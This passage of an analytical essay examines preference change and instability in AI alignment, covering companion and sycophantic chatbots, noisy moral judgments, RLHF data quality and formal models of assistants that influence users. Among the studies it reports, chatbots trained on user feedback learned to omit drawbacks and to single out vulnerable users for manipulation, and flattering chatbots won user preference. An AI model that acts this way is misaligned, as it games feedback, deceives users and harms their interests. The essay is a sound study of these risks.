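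It is also unclear how far the result applies to chatbots that people choose for themselves. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asked people who already had an AI companion to use an assigned "Study Bot" for several weeks. In the second week, their ratings of it diverged further from their ratings of their own companions on 16 of 22 measures. But they had rated their own companions only once, so those ratings might have faded too. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes two earlier studies. In a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, people found a chatbot less socially attractive over seven short conversations. In a five-week study by Chandra and others, attachment grew but dependency did not.

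### Which rating to believe

The friendly chatbots were still ahead after twenty sessions, but their lead had shrunk from 11 points to 4. A change that size can be enough to make a decision based on first impressions a bad one. Suppose a developer knows that the reserved version makes fewer errors and considers this worth 6 points of engagingness. The developer would choose the friendly version based on ratings after one session, but the reserved version based on ratings after twenty. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the friendly lead would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions, although feelings usually fade more and more slowly.

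Later ratings can be better for different reasons. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, participants often revised their first rating of an AI system's answer after acting on it, especially for accuracy and relevance. They had learned something about the answer, so the second rating corrects the first. When a feeling has worn off, the first rating was still accurate, because the user did enjoy that conversation. The later rating then deserves more weight mainly because a regular user has one first session and hundreds of later ones. A developer building something that people will use only once could reasonably rely on the first rating.

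### Flattery and human company

Asking people to compare chatbots avoids the effects of a changing response scale, but their choices can still reflect a first impression. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 Americans briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one raised objections. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming chatbot, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. These participants tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice.

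In a three-week trial, a separate group of 1,364 people each used one of the three chatbots, most of them for twelve conversations. Users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had listed the measure as exploratory. Both groups used a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone became less satisfied than they would have been without one. These also weren't the people who had chosen between the three chatbots, so we don't know whether those who prefer flattery are the ones it affects.

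Ibrahim and colleagues think that flattering AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants in both groups felt about equally well understood by other people. But those with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the chatbot, while for those with the flattering one the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, the narrower gap accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in social satisfaction. On this account, a user's friends have not become worse, and she may value them as much as ever, but she is comparing them with something that never misunderstands or contradicts her. In the notation used for the four chatbot users, *h* has changed, because these comparisons are part of a person's frame of reference.

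Habituation doesn't quite explain this. If people had got used to being understood without effort, the flattering chatbot should have lost some of its appeal, but users felt *more* understood by it as the weeks went on. Kirk and colleagues found the reverse for their friendly chatbots. The two trials used different models and questions, and everyone in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial discussed personal dilemmas, often about something unwise they were considering. The appeal of being told you are right may wear off more slowly than the appeal of being greeted like a friend.

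There are also some signs that preferences changed. Participants were generally still more inclined to take personal problems to friends and family than to the chatbot, but the difference was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. This may not mean that they had come to care less about people. In another of the studies, participants said they looked to people close to them for understanding and reassurance far more than to AI. If they then found that a chatbot also made them feel understood, they had learned a new way to get something they already wanted, though they may have mistaken agreement for understanding. Users of the flattering chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one did, which also counts against a deeper change in what they cared about.

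A raised standard is therefore the better explanation of the lower satisfaction, but the statistical support for it is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the gap in feeling understood. Someone who had quarrelled with her sister that week would probably report both a narrower gap and less satisfaction, without either causing the other. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether flattery turns people against those they are in conflict with. They found no increase in blame after one conversation, though twelve conversations might have a different effect.

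Taking the chatbot away would be a better test. If users had only raised their standards, their satisfaction with friends should recover after some weeks, whereas a real loss of interest in friends might last. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) comes closest to this test. Regular ChatGPT users who were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants became less lonely and more sociable, so at least some of whatever effect the assistants had on their interest in company was reversible. But ChatGPT isn't always flattering, and people who stop using it also get back at least 15 minutes a day, which these users may have spent with friends.

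## Repeated judgments about kidney patients: change of mind or noise

So far, a changed answer has usually meant that something about the person, or about how they use a rating scale, had changed. But people also answer the same question differently because they misread it, were in a hurry, or had no firm view. Such noise is a rival explanation for all four kinds of change. Suppose a man favours one of two options but picks the other one time in ten, at random. Any two of his answers will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time. If a thousand people like him were asked the same question twice, about 180 would give different answers, though nobody had changed their mind. Such errors also produced the artefact in the free-choice experiments.

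For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked members of the public which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. People could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart, each with 60 pairs of patients and lasting about 22 minutes. Of the 1,410 people who started, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. The results cover only those 404, so they may understate how unstable people's judgments are in general.

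Each patient was described by eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the patients' positions so that people wouldn't recognise them. Nearly all the facts favoured one patient in the easiest pairs, while four favoured each patient in the hardest. In one of the hardest pairs, patient A had waited nine years and patient B seven. A could also work longer hours, had no criminal record and was a healthier weight. B had four children while A had two, would gain 15 years of life instead of 10, didn't drink, and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

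### Stable answers and stable rules

*Response stability* is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match her more common answer. If she picks A eight times out of ten, it is 0.8. *Model stability* compares the rules that seem to lie behind her answers. For each session, the researchers fitted a statistical model that estimated how much weight she gave each fact. They then used the models from two sessions to predict her choices for 10,000 random pairs, and corrected for agreement that would occur by chance:

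model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

Priya and Tom are invented participants. In the first four sessions, Priya gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer, and from the fifth session she gives it to the one with more children. Tom never changes how he weighs the eight facts, but he rates the two patients in the hard pair almost equally, so a moment's inattention can change his answer.

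| Answers to the hard pair | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Response stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | A, A | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | 0.8 |
| Tom | A, A | A, B | A, A | B, A | A, A | 0.8 |

Response stability ignores the order of the answers, so it is the same for Priya and Tom. Model stability distinguishes them better because Priya's old and new rules agree on only about half of random pairs. Her model stability between the last two sessions is therefore near zero, while Tom's should stay fairly high. An easy pair in which the same patient had both waited longer and had more children would not have revealed Priya's change.

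Tom also contradicts himself within a single session. This is good evidence of noise, because few people revise their values twice in 22 minutes. The researchers showed each repeated pair twice per session, so they could have measured how often participants contradicted themselves within a session, but they don't report this separately.

### How often answers changed

People departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair. The upper figure is more serious than it sounds, because someone who tossed a coin at all six showings of a pair would depart from her "usual" answer only about 34 per cent of the time. Whichever answer came up more often would count as usual.

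People departed more often when a pair was difficult, when they took more facts into account and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But noise would also affect difficult pairs most. In the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models, a person picks the lower-scoring of two options 6 per cent of the time if the scores are 2.75 points apart, and 20 per cent of the time if they are 1.4 points apart. The study found the same range, which could therefore arise without anyone changing their mind. The measure of difficulty also depends on weights estimated from a person's other answers. Careless answers push those weights towards zero, which makes every pair look difficult, so part of the association between difficulty and departures may come from the method.

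A better sign that some people's rules changed is that models fitted to sessions further apart in time agreed less. Steady noise would produce the same amount of disagreement however long the gap. The effect was small, though, with a correlation of −0.12.

### Why some people's rules became simpler

The researchers divided participants at the median on both measures. People with stable answers came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them, while people with unstable answers kept using many facts. People unstable on both measures gave the facts quite different weights from one session to the next. They may have kept changing their priorities, or often answered at random. Sixty noisy answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so even Tom's models would differ somewhat between sessions.

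The people who simplified their rules were therefore mostly not the ones who contradicted themselves. They may have thought it over and decided that some facts shouldn't count, or they may have been tired, or practised enough to look for the decisive fact first. Keswani and colleagues discuss the first two explanations and point out that they call for opposite responses. An AI system should learn from people's later answers if they were working out what they thought, but from their earlier ones if they were tired.

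If tiredness makes a person's rule simpler, the rule should simplify towards the end of each session and return to normal after the two days before the next. A rule simplified by reflection would still be simple at the start of the next session. Boredom with the whole study might last longer than tiredness, and a retest after a month's break would help to detect it. Practice is harder to tell from reflection, but it might be possible using pairs of patients who are equal on the fact a person relies on most. Someone who has only learned to check waiting times first will use the other facts when the waiting times are equal, while someone who has decided that nothing else matters will have no reason to choose either patient.

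People who finished all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with stable answers gave the ratings that matched the fitted models worst, naming more facts than they seemed to use. This is slight evidence against reflection, since a person who had concluded that only waiting time matters would presumably have said so. But the difference between the groups was borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the facts or described their strategy in their own words.

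### Asking people why they changed

Asking the same question a third time can help to separate a change of mind from noise. A real change should usually last. Under pure noise, someone who has switched is as likely to switch back as to stay, provided that both answers are equally common overall. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) applied this idea to six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. When 288 people judged the same dilemmas twice, about a week apart, 14 per cent of the judgments crossed from one side of the scale to the other. After another week, 241 of these people answered again, and those who had crossed the first time were more likely to cross again than those who had not, which suggests that most of them had not found a good reason for their new view.

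When the researchers asked people directly, about 16 per cent said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one of them. These people accounted for about 19 per cent of the crossings between the first two rounds, so they crossed only slightly more often than everyone else.

Even a sincere explanation may be wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as though they had chosen it, and people noticed only 9 per cent of the time. One participant had picked a reply about why people call Lucifer the morning star, then defended the other reply as "specific and accurate", though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The page showed only one reply, so some people may have trusted it over their own memory.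 Some of the explanations also fit the original choice. But a developer who asks users why their answers changed can expect some of the reasons to be made up afterwards.

An experiment would be more reliable than asking participants. Between two sessions, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of them new evidence about how heavy drinking affects a transplant. If their judgments shifted in the direction the evidence supports and remained there a month later, they would have learned something. Noise would scatter the answers of both halves equally. The experiment would show how large and lasting a change from learning is in this task, though it wouldn't explain why people in the other half changed.

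### Which answers an AI system should follow

Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral views, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore arbitrary ones, such as those caused by lapses of attention. To see how instability affects prediction, they trained three kinds of model to predict participants' choices. All three had higher error rates for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap ranged from 16 percentage points, for a small neural network trained on each person separately, to 5, for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, though GPT-2 predicted every group worse.

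Some of these errors don't reflect a flaw in the model. If Tom departs from his own rule 20 per cent of the time, a model that has learned the rule perfectly will still fail to match 20 per cent of his answers. By the researchers' own standard, the model's answers would be the right ones in those cases, because it is meant to ignore his lapses. More worryingly, for people unstable on both measures, the errors grew over time in three of the four tests. That suggests their rules were drifting, although growing carelessness would have the same effect.

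The demand is reasonable but hard to meet, as Priya and Tom show. If Tom errs at random one time in five, his latest answer is wrong one time in five, but the majority of ten answers is wrong only about one time in fifty. For Priya, though, the majority reflects a view she has given up. A developer can use methods that give recent answers more weight or methods that resist noise, but needs to know why the answers changed to choose between them.

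Even knowing why a person's judgments changed may not be enough to decide whether to follow the new ones. Suppose Priya changed her rule after a friend died and left young children. She had no lapse of attention, but she learned nothing new about kidney patients. Whether an AI system that allocates kidneys should follow her new rule depends on what makes a change of values worth respecting, which we can't determine by collecting more data about Priya.

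If a developer does nothing about noise, the reward model will usually learn preferences that are too weak. Suppose people prefer one reply to another by 2 points, so that they choose it 88 per cent of the time. If one label in five flips at random, that reply wins only 73 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1 point. When Wu deliberately reversed labels, reversing about a sixth of them halved the gap in one reward model, and reversing about a third halved it in another. The usual measure, how often the model picks the right reply, barely changed at first. With a tenth of the labels reversed, accuracy in one model fell by less than one percentage point.

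### Answers without a preference behind them

Tom has a settled view, though his answers sometimes fail to express it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many people who rate AI replies have no such view. Some of their answers are *non-attitudes*, given only because the task requires an answer. Others are *constructed preferences*, formed on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Survey researchers have known about both for decades. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues were so weakly related from one occasion to the next that many people seemed to have no opinion.

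Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two existing datasets. In PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of these pairs. In a wider comparison in their appendix, the figure was about 55 per cent, so the rate depends heavily on which items count as similar.

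They then examined 44 of the conflicts, in which a person had given different scores to exactly the same reply. One person scored a chatbot's polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 57 per cent of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as constructed preferences. Because they picked the cases for being inconsistent, these percentages don't describe feedback in general. They also classified the cases largely by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and the like became non-attitudes almost by definition. The person who scored the greeting might still have reliably preferred it to a rude one, but had no settled idea of what 50 meant.

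The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains Americans' ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts the average rating by 13.2 points and reverses the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. But the 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

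The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. It tracks how much a person's ratings vary across different requests on the same theme, compared with random sets of requests, rather than across repeats of the same question. Someone who sees no harm in a question about how a school records grades, but considerable harm in a request for pupils' personal details, counts as less consistent than someone who condemns both. The 18.6 per cent therefore shows that the choice of raters matters, but it is poor evidence that anyone made up their answers.

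The test with reworded requests is more convincing. On three pairs of requests meant to be equivalent, 17 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and raters scored the second reactor request 15 points lower on average, so many of them may have seen a real difference.

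### What a made-up answer can still show

Although their figures are weaker than they look, Ghafouri and colleagues raise the possibility, relevant to every case of apparent adaptation, that the person never had a preference. Suppose Anna, who said she wanted long answers from her chatbot and six months later said she wanted short ones, never cared about length and ticked a box each time only because the form required an answer. She had no preference either time, so she can't have an adaptive one, and she hasn't learned anything or changed her tastes. An observer who knew that long answers had disappeared in between might well diagnose sour grapes. If she had instead begun with no view and come to prefer short answers *because* they were all she could get, that preference would be adaptive.

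Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a constructed answer can still be informative. If someone chooses reply A in 75 per cent of the contexts in which a developer might ask, she has a weak preference for A, equivalent to a gap of about 1.1 points in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developer can reasonably train on it. Even contradictory answers can be informative. One person scored a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Perhaps the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If so, the person cares about both balance and frankness but hasn't decided how to trade them off, and asking about each separately would tell a developer more than either score.

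How strongly people state a preference may also help predict whether it will last. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI replies, then compared them again three days later. They favoured the same reply 74 per cent of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59 per cent of the time when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the difference could easily be chance. But even the weaker preferences probably carried some information, because someone choosing at random from the five possible answers would have favoured the same reply only 40 per cent of the time.

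Collecting more answers would reveal weak preferences like these, since random errors tend to cancel. It would not remove the influence of a wording or layout that everyone saw, so a developer could end up measuring very precisely how people react to one version of a question. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore suggest rewording some items as well as repeating others. They estimate that repeating one item in twenty would add only $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeating items would identify people whose answers keep changing, but it could not distinguish those who have no view from those who construct a new one each time.

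## Assistants that change the users they learn from: a formal model

An AI assistant that learns what its users want can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the paper's example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health. She would then eat badly and be happy about it, which would have horrified her earlier self.

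### The parts of the model

The standard description of an agent that acts step by step is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a single reward function, which scores every step, and the agent looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues' version, the *dynamic reward MDP*, has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world outside the person
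- Θ, the person's possible states of mind, each written θ
- *A*, the actions open to the system
- *T*, the probability of each next state of the world and of mind, given the present ones and the system's action
- *R*θ, a separate reward function for each θ, which scores a step as the person would in that state of mind

The system's actions can therefore change the person who scores them. Each reward function also scores steps the person takes in a different state of mind, much as a sober man can have a view about what he does when drunk.

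A state of mind here includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from her at that moment. Current techniques can't cleanly separate what she values from what she believes or how she feels, so θ combines *u*, *p* and *h*, the three things that distinguished the four chatbot users. For example, someone who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten may look as though her values have changed. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count such cases, but they doubt that developers can always exclude them.

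### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them for one step turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and one step without them turns him back.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for leaving him alone | Score for showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the system always to show it. No policy is best by both reward functions, so the case is *normatively ambiguous*, and a developer has to decide which Bob's scores to use.

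One option is to score each step by Bob's values at the time, which gives the *real-time reward*. Over *H* steps, leaving him alone scores 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Leaving him alone therefore scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but lower over three (30 against 100) and over ten (100 against 800). Natural Bob's values would give ten steps of conspiracy theories a total of −1,000, but the real-time reward uses those values only for the first step.

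Recommender systems that maximise long-run engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Similarly, the growing attachment that the four-week trial found would raise the reward of a companion chatbot trained on return visits.

If the scores are right and natural Bob's points are worth the same as influenced Bob's, a defender of real-time reward could say that conversion is good for Bob, since he loses 100 once and gains 100 every day afterwards. But that equivalence is as doubtful here as it was for Pettigrew's past and future selves. Natural Bob might try to protect himself by raising his objection to −10,000, but influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no end.

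Another option is to learn Bob's values at the start and score everything by them. If he starts out natural, the system leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one and would draw him back in if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot could lock in a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking if the patient approved of them when signing up.

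Maximising someone's initial values can even drive him away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates it. The assistant should keep encouraging him forever according to his initial values, though each step loses 10 points according to his current ones.

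### Looking further ahead

Converting Bob raises the system's total score only if the system counts at least three steps, so a shorter *horizon* would protect him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average score after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system with a long enough horizon always scores highest by causing the change.

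Short horizons create a different problem. A system that counts only the next click will serve clickbait, which gets that click but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A longer horizon gives the system a reason to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

These are toy examples with invented numbers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn such strategies. Williams and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed themselves and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave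 out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. As with Bob, it got better ratings by changing the person who gave them. They call this set-up unrealistic, so the result shows that a model can learn the strategy when it raises ratings, but not how often it would raise them with real people.

In another set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or theft. A few, whom the researchers had described to the chatbot as gullible or over-dependent, gave high ratings if it encouraged them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour would see little wrong. The chatbot replied only once in each conversation, so it was exploiting a weakness that users already had instead of giving them new wants.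 Filtering out bad conversations with another language model before training helped in some settings, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight things a developer might tell a system to maximise. Several depend on how a person's values would have developed if the system had done nothing, which they call *natural reward evolution*.

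| Objective | Whose values score each step | Best policy for Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at that step | Convert him, if the horizon is three steps or more | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Convert him, even over a single step | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Keep him as he starts | Locks in early values, and can make him miserable later |
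| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving his values, and can still cause harmful changes |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at that step, but the system may not alter how his values develop | Leave him alone | Rules out welcome influence, and may leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | Bob's now, counting one step only | Keep him as he is | Allows clickbait, and gives up planning ahead |
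| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still drive him away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD requires a policy to meet two conditions. First, it must be *unambiguously desirable*, which means that every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Second, no other unambiguously desirable policy may score higher under at least one of those reward functions and at least as high under all the others.

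If Bob starts out natural, the assistant leaves him alone under five of the eight objectives. But under three of those five (initial, natural shifts and myopic reward), it pushes Derek into poetry and serves clickbait. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid both mistakes, but they make the assistant very cautious. They also require a clear definition of "doing nothing", which is hard to give for systems such as social media feeds, where any selection of posts affects the reader.

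Standard RLHF resembles final reward in that people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. RLHF is also myopic if it considers only one reply at a time. These comparisons are loose, and Carroll and colleagues had to simplify real training methods to make them.

### The same numbers, a different story

Diana is tired and lying on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she exercises and feels energetic. She then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

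Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that if it is right to nudge Diana but wrong to convert Bob, no rule that uses only the states, actions, transitions and scores can get both right. Switching to another objective in the table doesn't help. Privileged reward could give different answers for the two, but only if a developer had already decided to trust energetic Diana and natural Bob.

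Some readers will think the trainer should leave Diana alone too, since that is what she wants when the trainer has to decide. Carroll and colleagues accept that nudging her may be paternalistic. But their argument requires only one pair of stories with the same numbers and different right answers, and such pairs are easy to invent.

The same numbers could describe an assistant that orders Bob's lunch. It can order his usual burger, which counts as doing nothing, or a meal from a Korean restaurant. At first, Bob scores the Korean meal at −100 and the burger at 10. After one Korean meal, he scores Korean meals at 100 and burgers at −100. Eating a burger returns both scores to their original values.

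This could be sour grapes. The assistant has stopped listing the burger bar, so Bob assumes it has closed and decides that burgers were always too greasy. When a burger next arrives, he wants burgers again.

The change could be learning. Bob has always wanted to stay alert in the afternoon, and he discovers that he is alert after a Korean lunch and that burgers had been making him sleepy. For this explanation to fit the numbers exactly, he would have to forget what he had learned whenever he ate another burger.

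It could also be a change of taste. Bob knew all about both lunches, but he starts to love chilli and to find burgers bland. Like the tea drinker's fondness for tea, his new taste fades when he stops eating chilli.

The return to his old scores fits sour grapes best under Elster's reversibility test, so the transitions can give a developer some evidence about the kind of change. But if the change were permanent in the model, both learning and lasting indoctrination would fit better.

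Habituation alone can't produce these numbers, because it leaves Bob's ranking unchanged. Suppose a Korean meal adds 200 to every score he gives next time, so that he scores another Korean meal at 100 and a burger at 210. He still prefers burgers. But a system that learns only from ratings of the meals it orders would never receive the 210 if it kept ordering Korean food. Ten Korean meals would earn 800 points and ten burgers 100, so the system would get more real-time reward by getting him used to food he likes less.

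One could object that Carroll and colleagues' model leaves out whatever distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, and that a better model would include it. They partly agree, but doubt that developers could record everything relevant. Some of the information is missing because θ mixes beliefs with everything else. Bob's conversion consists largely of acquiring false beliefs, whereas Diana's is largely a change of mood. A developer who modelled beliefs separately could score each step as a well-informed Bob would, an approach Carroll and colleagues mention. This would probably settle his case, though somebody would have to decide what counts as well informed, and it wouldn't settle whether to respect his new love of chilli. A richer model can record how a change came about, but its designer still has to decide which causes discredit a change.

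### Asking people how they want to change

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that any ethics of preference change must take account of meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. Diana may wish she liked exercise, for example, while Bob may dread becoming a conspiracy theorist. They add *preference-change preferences*, which concern how a preference forms. A man might be glad to learn to like opera from a friend but object to acquiring the same taste from subliminal messages. Drawing on Colburn, they accept learning and character planning as ways of changing preferences, and reject manipulation and induced addiction. They don't give meta-preferences complete authority, since a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

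Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply the idea to recommendations in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They were responding partly to Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), who proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that users' preferences be kept within a range of "safe shifts", such as the changes they would undergo without the system's interference. Ashton and Franklin object that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. They propose that it ask permission first, much as film classification warns viewers about a film's contents. It could also tell a user that it has inferred a liking for, say, 1970s musicals, and let the user reply that this was a passing whim.

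Bob's reward functions score steps, not changes from one state of mind to another, so they can express such wishes only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include them. The simplest way would be to penalize the system for causing a change that Bob objects to beforehand. With a penalty of 1,000 points, showing him conspiracy theories would score 100*H* − 1,200. Over 13 steps, that is less than the score for leaving him alone (100 against 130), but over 14 steps it is more (200 against 140). Enough steps will outweigh any fixed penalty, so to protect Bob reliably his objection has to work as a veto. But a veto would rule out too much, just as requiring approval beforehand did in the case of parenthood.

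Meta-preferences can be adapted too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could deliberately change a user's meta-preferences and then change his other preferences with his permission. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, but accept that an experience such as chronic illness can alter them. Meta-preferences can also adapt without a recommender, since the wish of Friedman's obedient wife to be obedient may itself be an adaptation. Asking for her preferences about her meta-preferences raises the same problem, because those could be adapted as well.

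A developer could try to prevent tampering by recording people's meta-preferences before they first use the system. But this has the same fault as the initial reward objective. A patient who starts therapy believing that he ought to dwell on his failings would be held to that belief. Following his latest meta-preferences would repeat the fault of final reward, since a system could earn his approval by changing him. Early meta-preferences seem more useful as a warning. If Bob once said that he never wanted to become a conspiracy theorist and now asks for more conspiracy theories, the system has a good reason to stop and have someone investigate what happened in between.

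### The freedom to stop

Nora Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that developers can fail by building systems that either cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. Lock-in is a failure of the second kind, and a developer who worries only about manipulation may overlook it.

Under Ammann's provisional test, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and the more easily she can slow, stop or redirect it, regardless of whether the result is good. This partly separates Bob from Diana. Diana has a good deal of control if she installed the trainer and can silence it at any time, while Bob has none if the system converts him in a single step. The test also counts against the assistant that hides the burger bar in the lunch story, because Bob can't change course towards an option he believes has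 gone.

This test is less affected by adaptation than a test of approval, because whether a feed has a working off switch doesn't depend on how Bob feels about it. But whether he uses the switch does depend on his feelings, and Influenced Bob would leave the feed on and say, correctly, that he was free to turn it off. The switch protects him only if the change is slow enough for him to notice it while he still objects. The test also can't be a strict requirement, because parenthood would fail it.

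### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limits that apply whether or not a user objects. They also call these "meta-preferences", although the limits come from their framework and not from the user. The table lists all five, with a judgment of whether a system could get round each one by changing the user.

| Limit | What it requires of the system | Could changing the user defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
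| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between a person's urges, goals, identity and values below a set level | Yes, because a wholehearted convert has little inner conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | Avoid a course of events that the person rejects at the end | Yes, because influenced Bob approves |
| Bounded influence | Keep preferences close to where a baseline policy would have led them | Not easily, but the baseline may already include adaptation |
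| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding factual errors to the beliefs behind preferences | No, provided that the evidence doesn't come from the user |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Preserve the person's options when her preferences are unclear | Partly, because a more predictable user leaves less uncertainty |

Epistemic integrity is the best defence against Bob's conversion, since his approval can't make a false theory true, but it doesn't protect against changes of taste. Empowerment is most relevant to adaptive preferences, because a person has less reason to stop wanting something if the system keeps it available.

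For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance Δ(*t*) between the person's expected preferences at each time *t* under the system's policy and those under the baseline. The sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period must stay within a budget *B*, and no single Δ(*t*) may exceed a cap δ.

Suppose Bob's liking for conspiracy theories, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have stayed at 0.1 without the system. The system raises it by 0.02 a week for ten weeks, to 0.3, and then stops. His weekly distances from 0.1, which grow from 0.02 to 0.20, add up to 1.1. Each further week at 0.3 adds another 0.2, even though the system no longer influences him. The total would exceed a budget of 2 five weeks later unless Bob drifted back. The budget therefore penalises lasting changes most, including the lasting benefits of a good education.

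Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula compares Bob with the baseline in the same week, not with himself a week earlier. A cap of 0.05 would stop him at 0.15 however slowly he got there. The formula also compares only averages, so if the baseline is 0.5 and a policy is equally likely to send him to 0.1 or 0.9, the measured influence is zero. A better formula could fix both problems.

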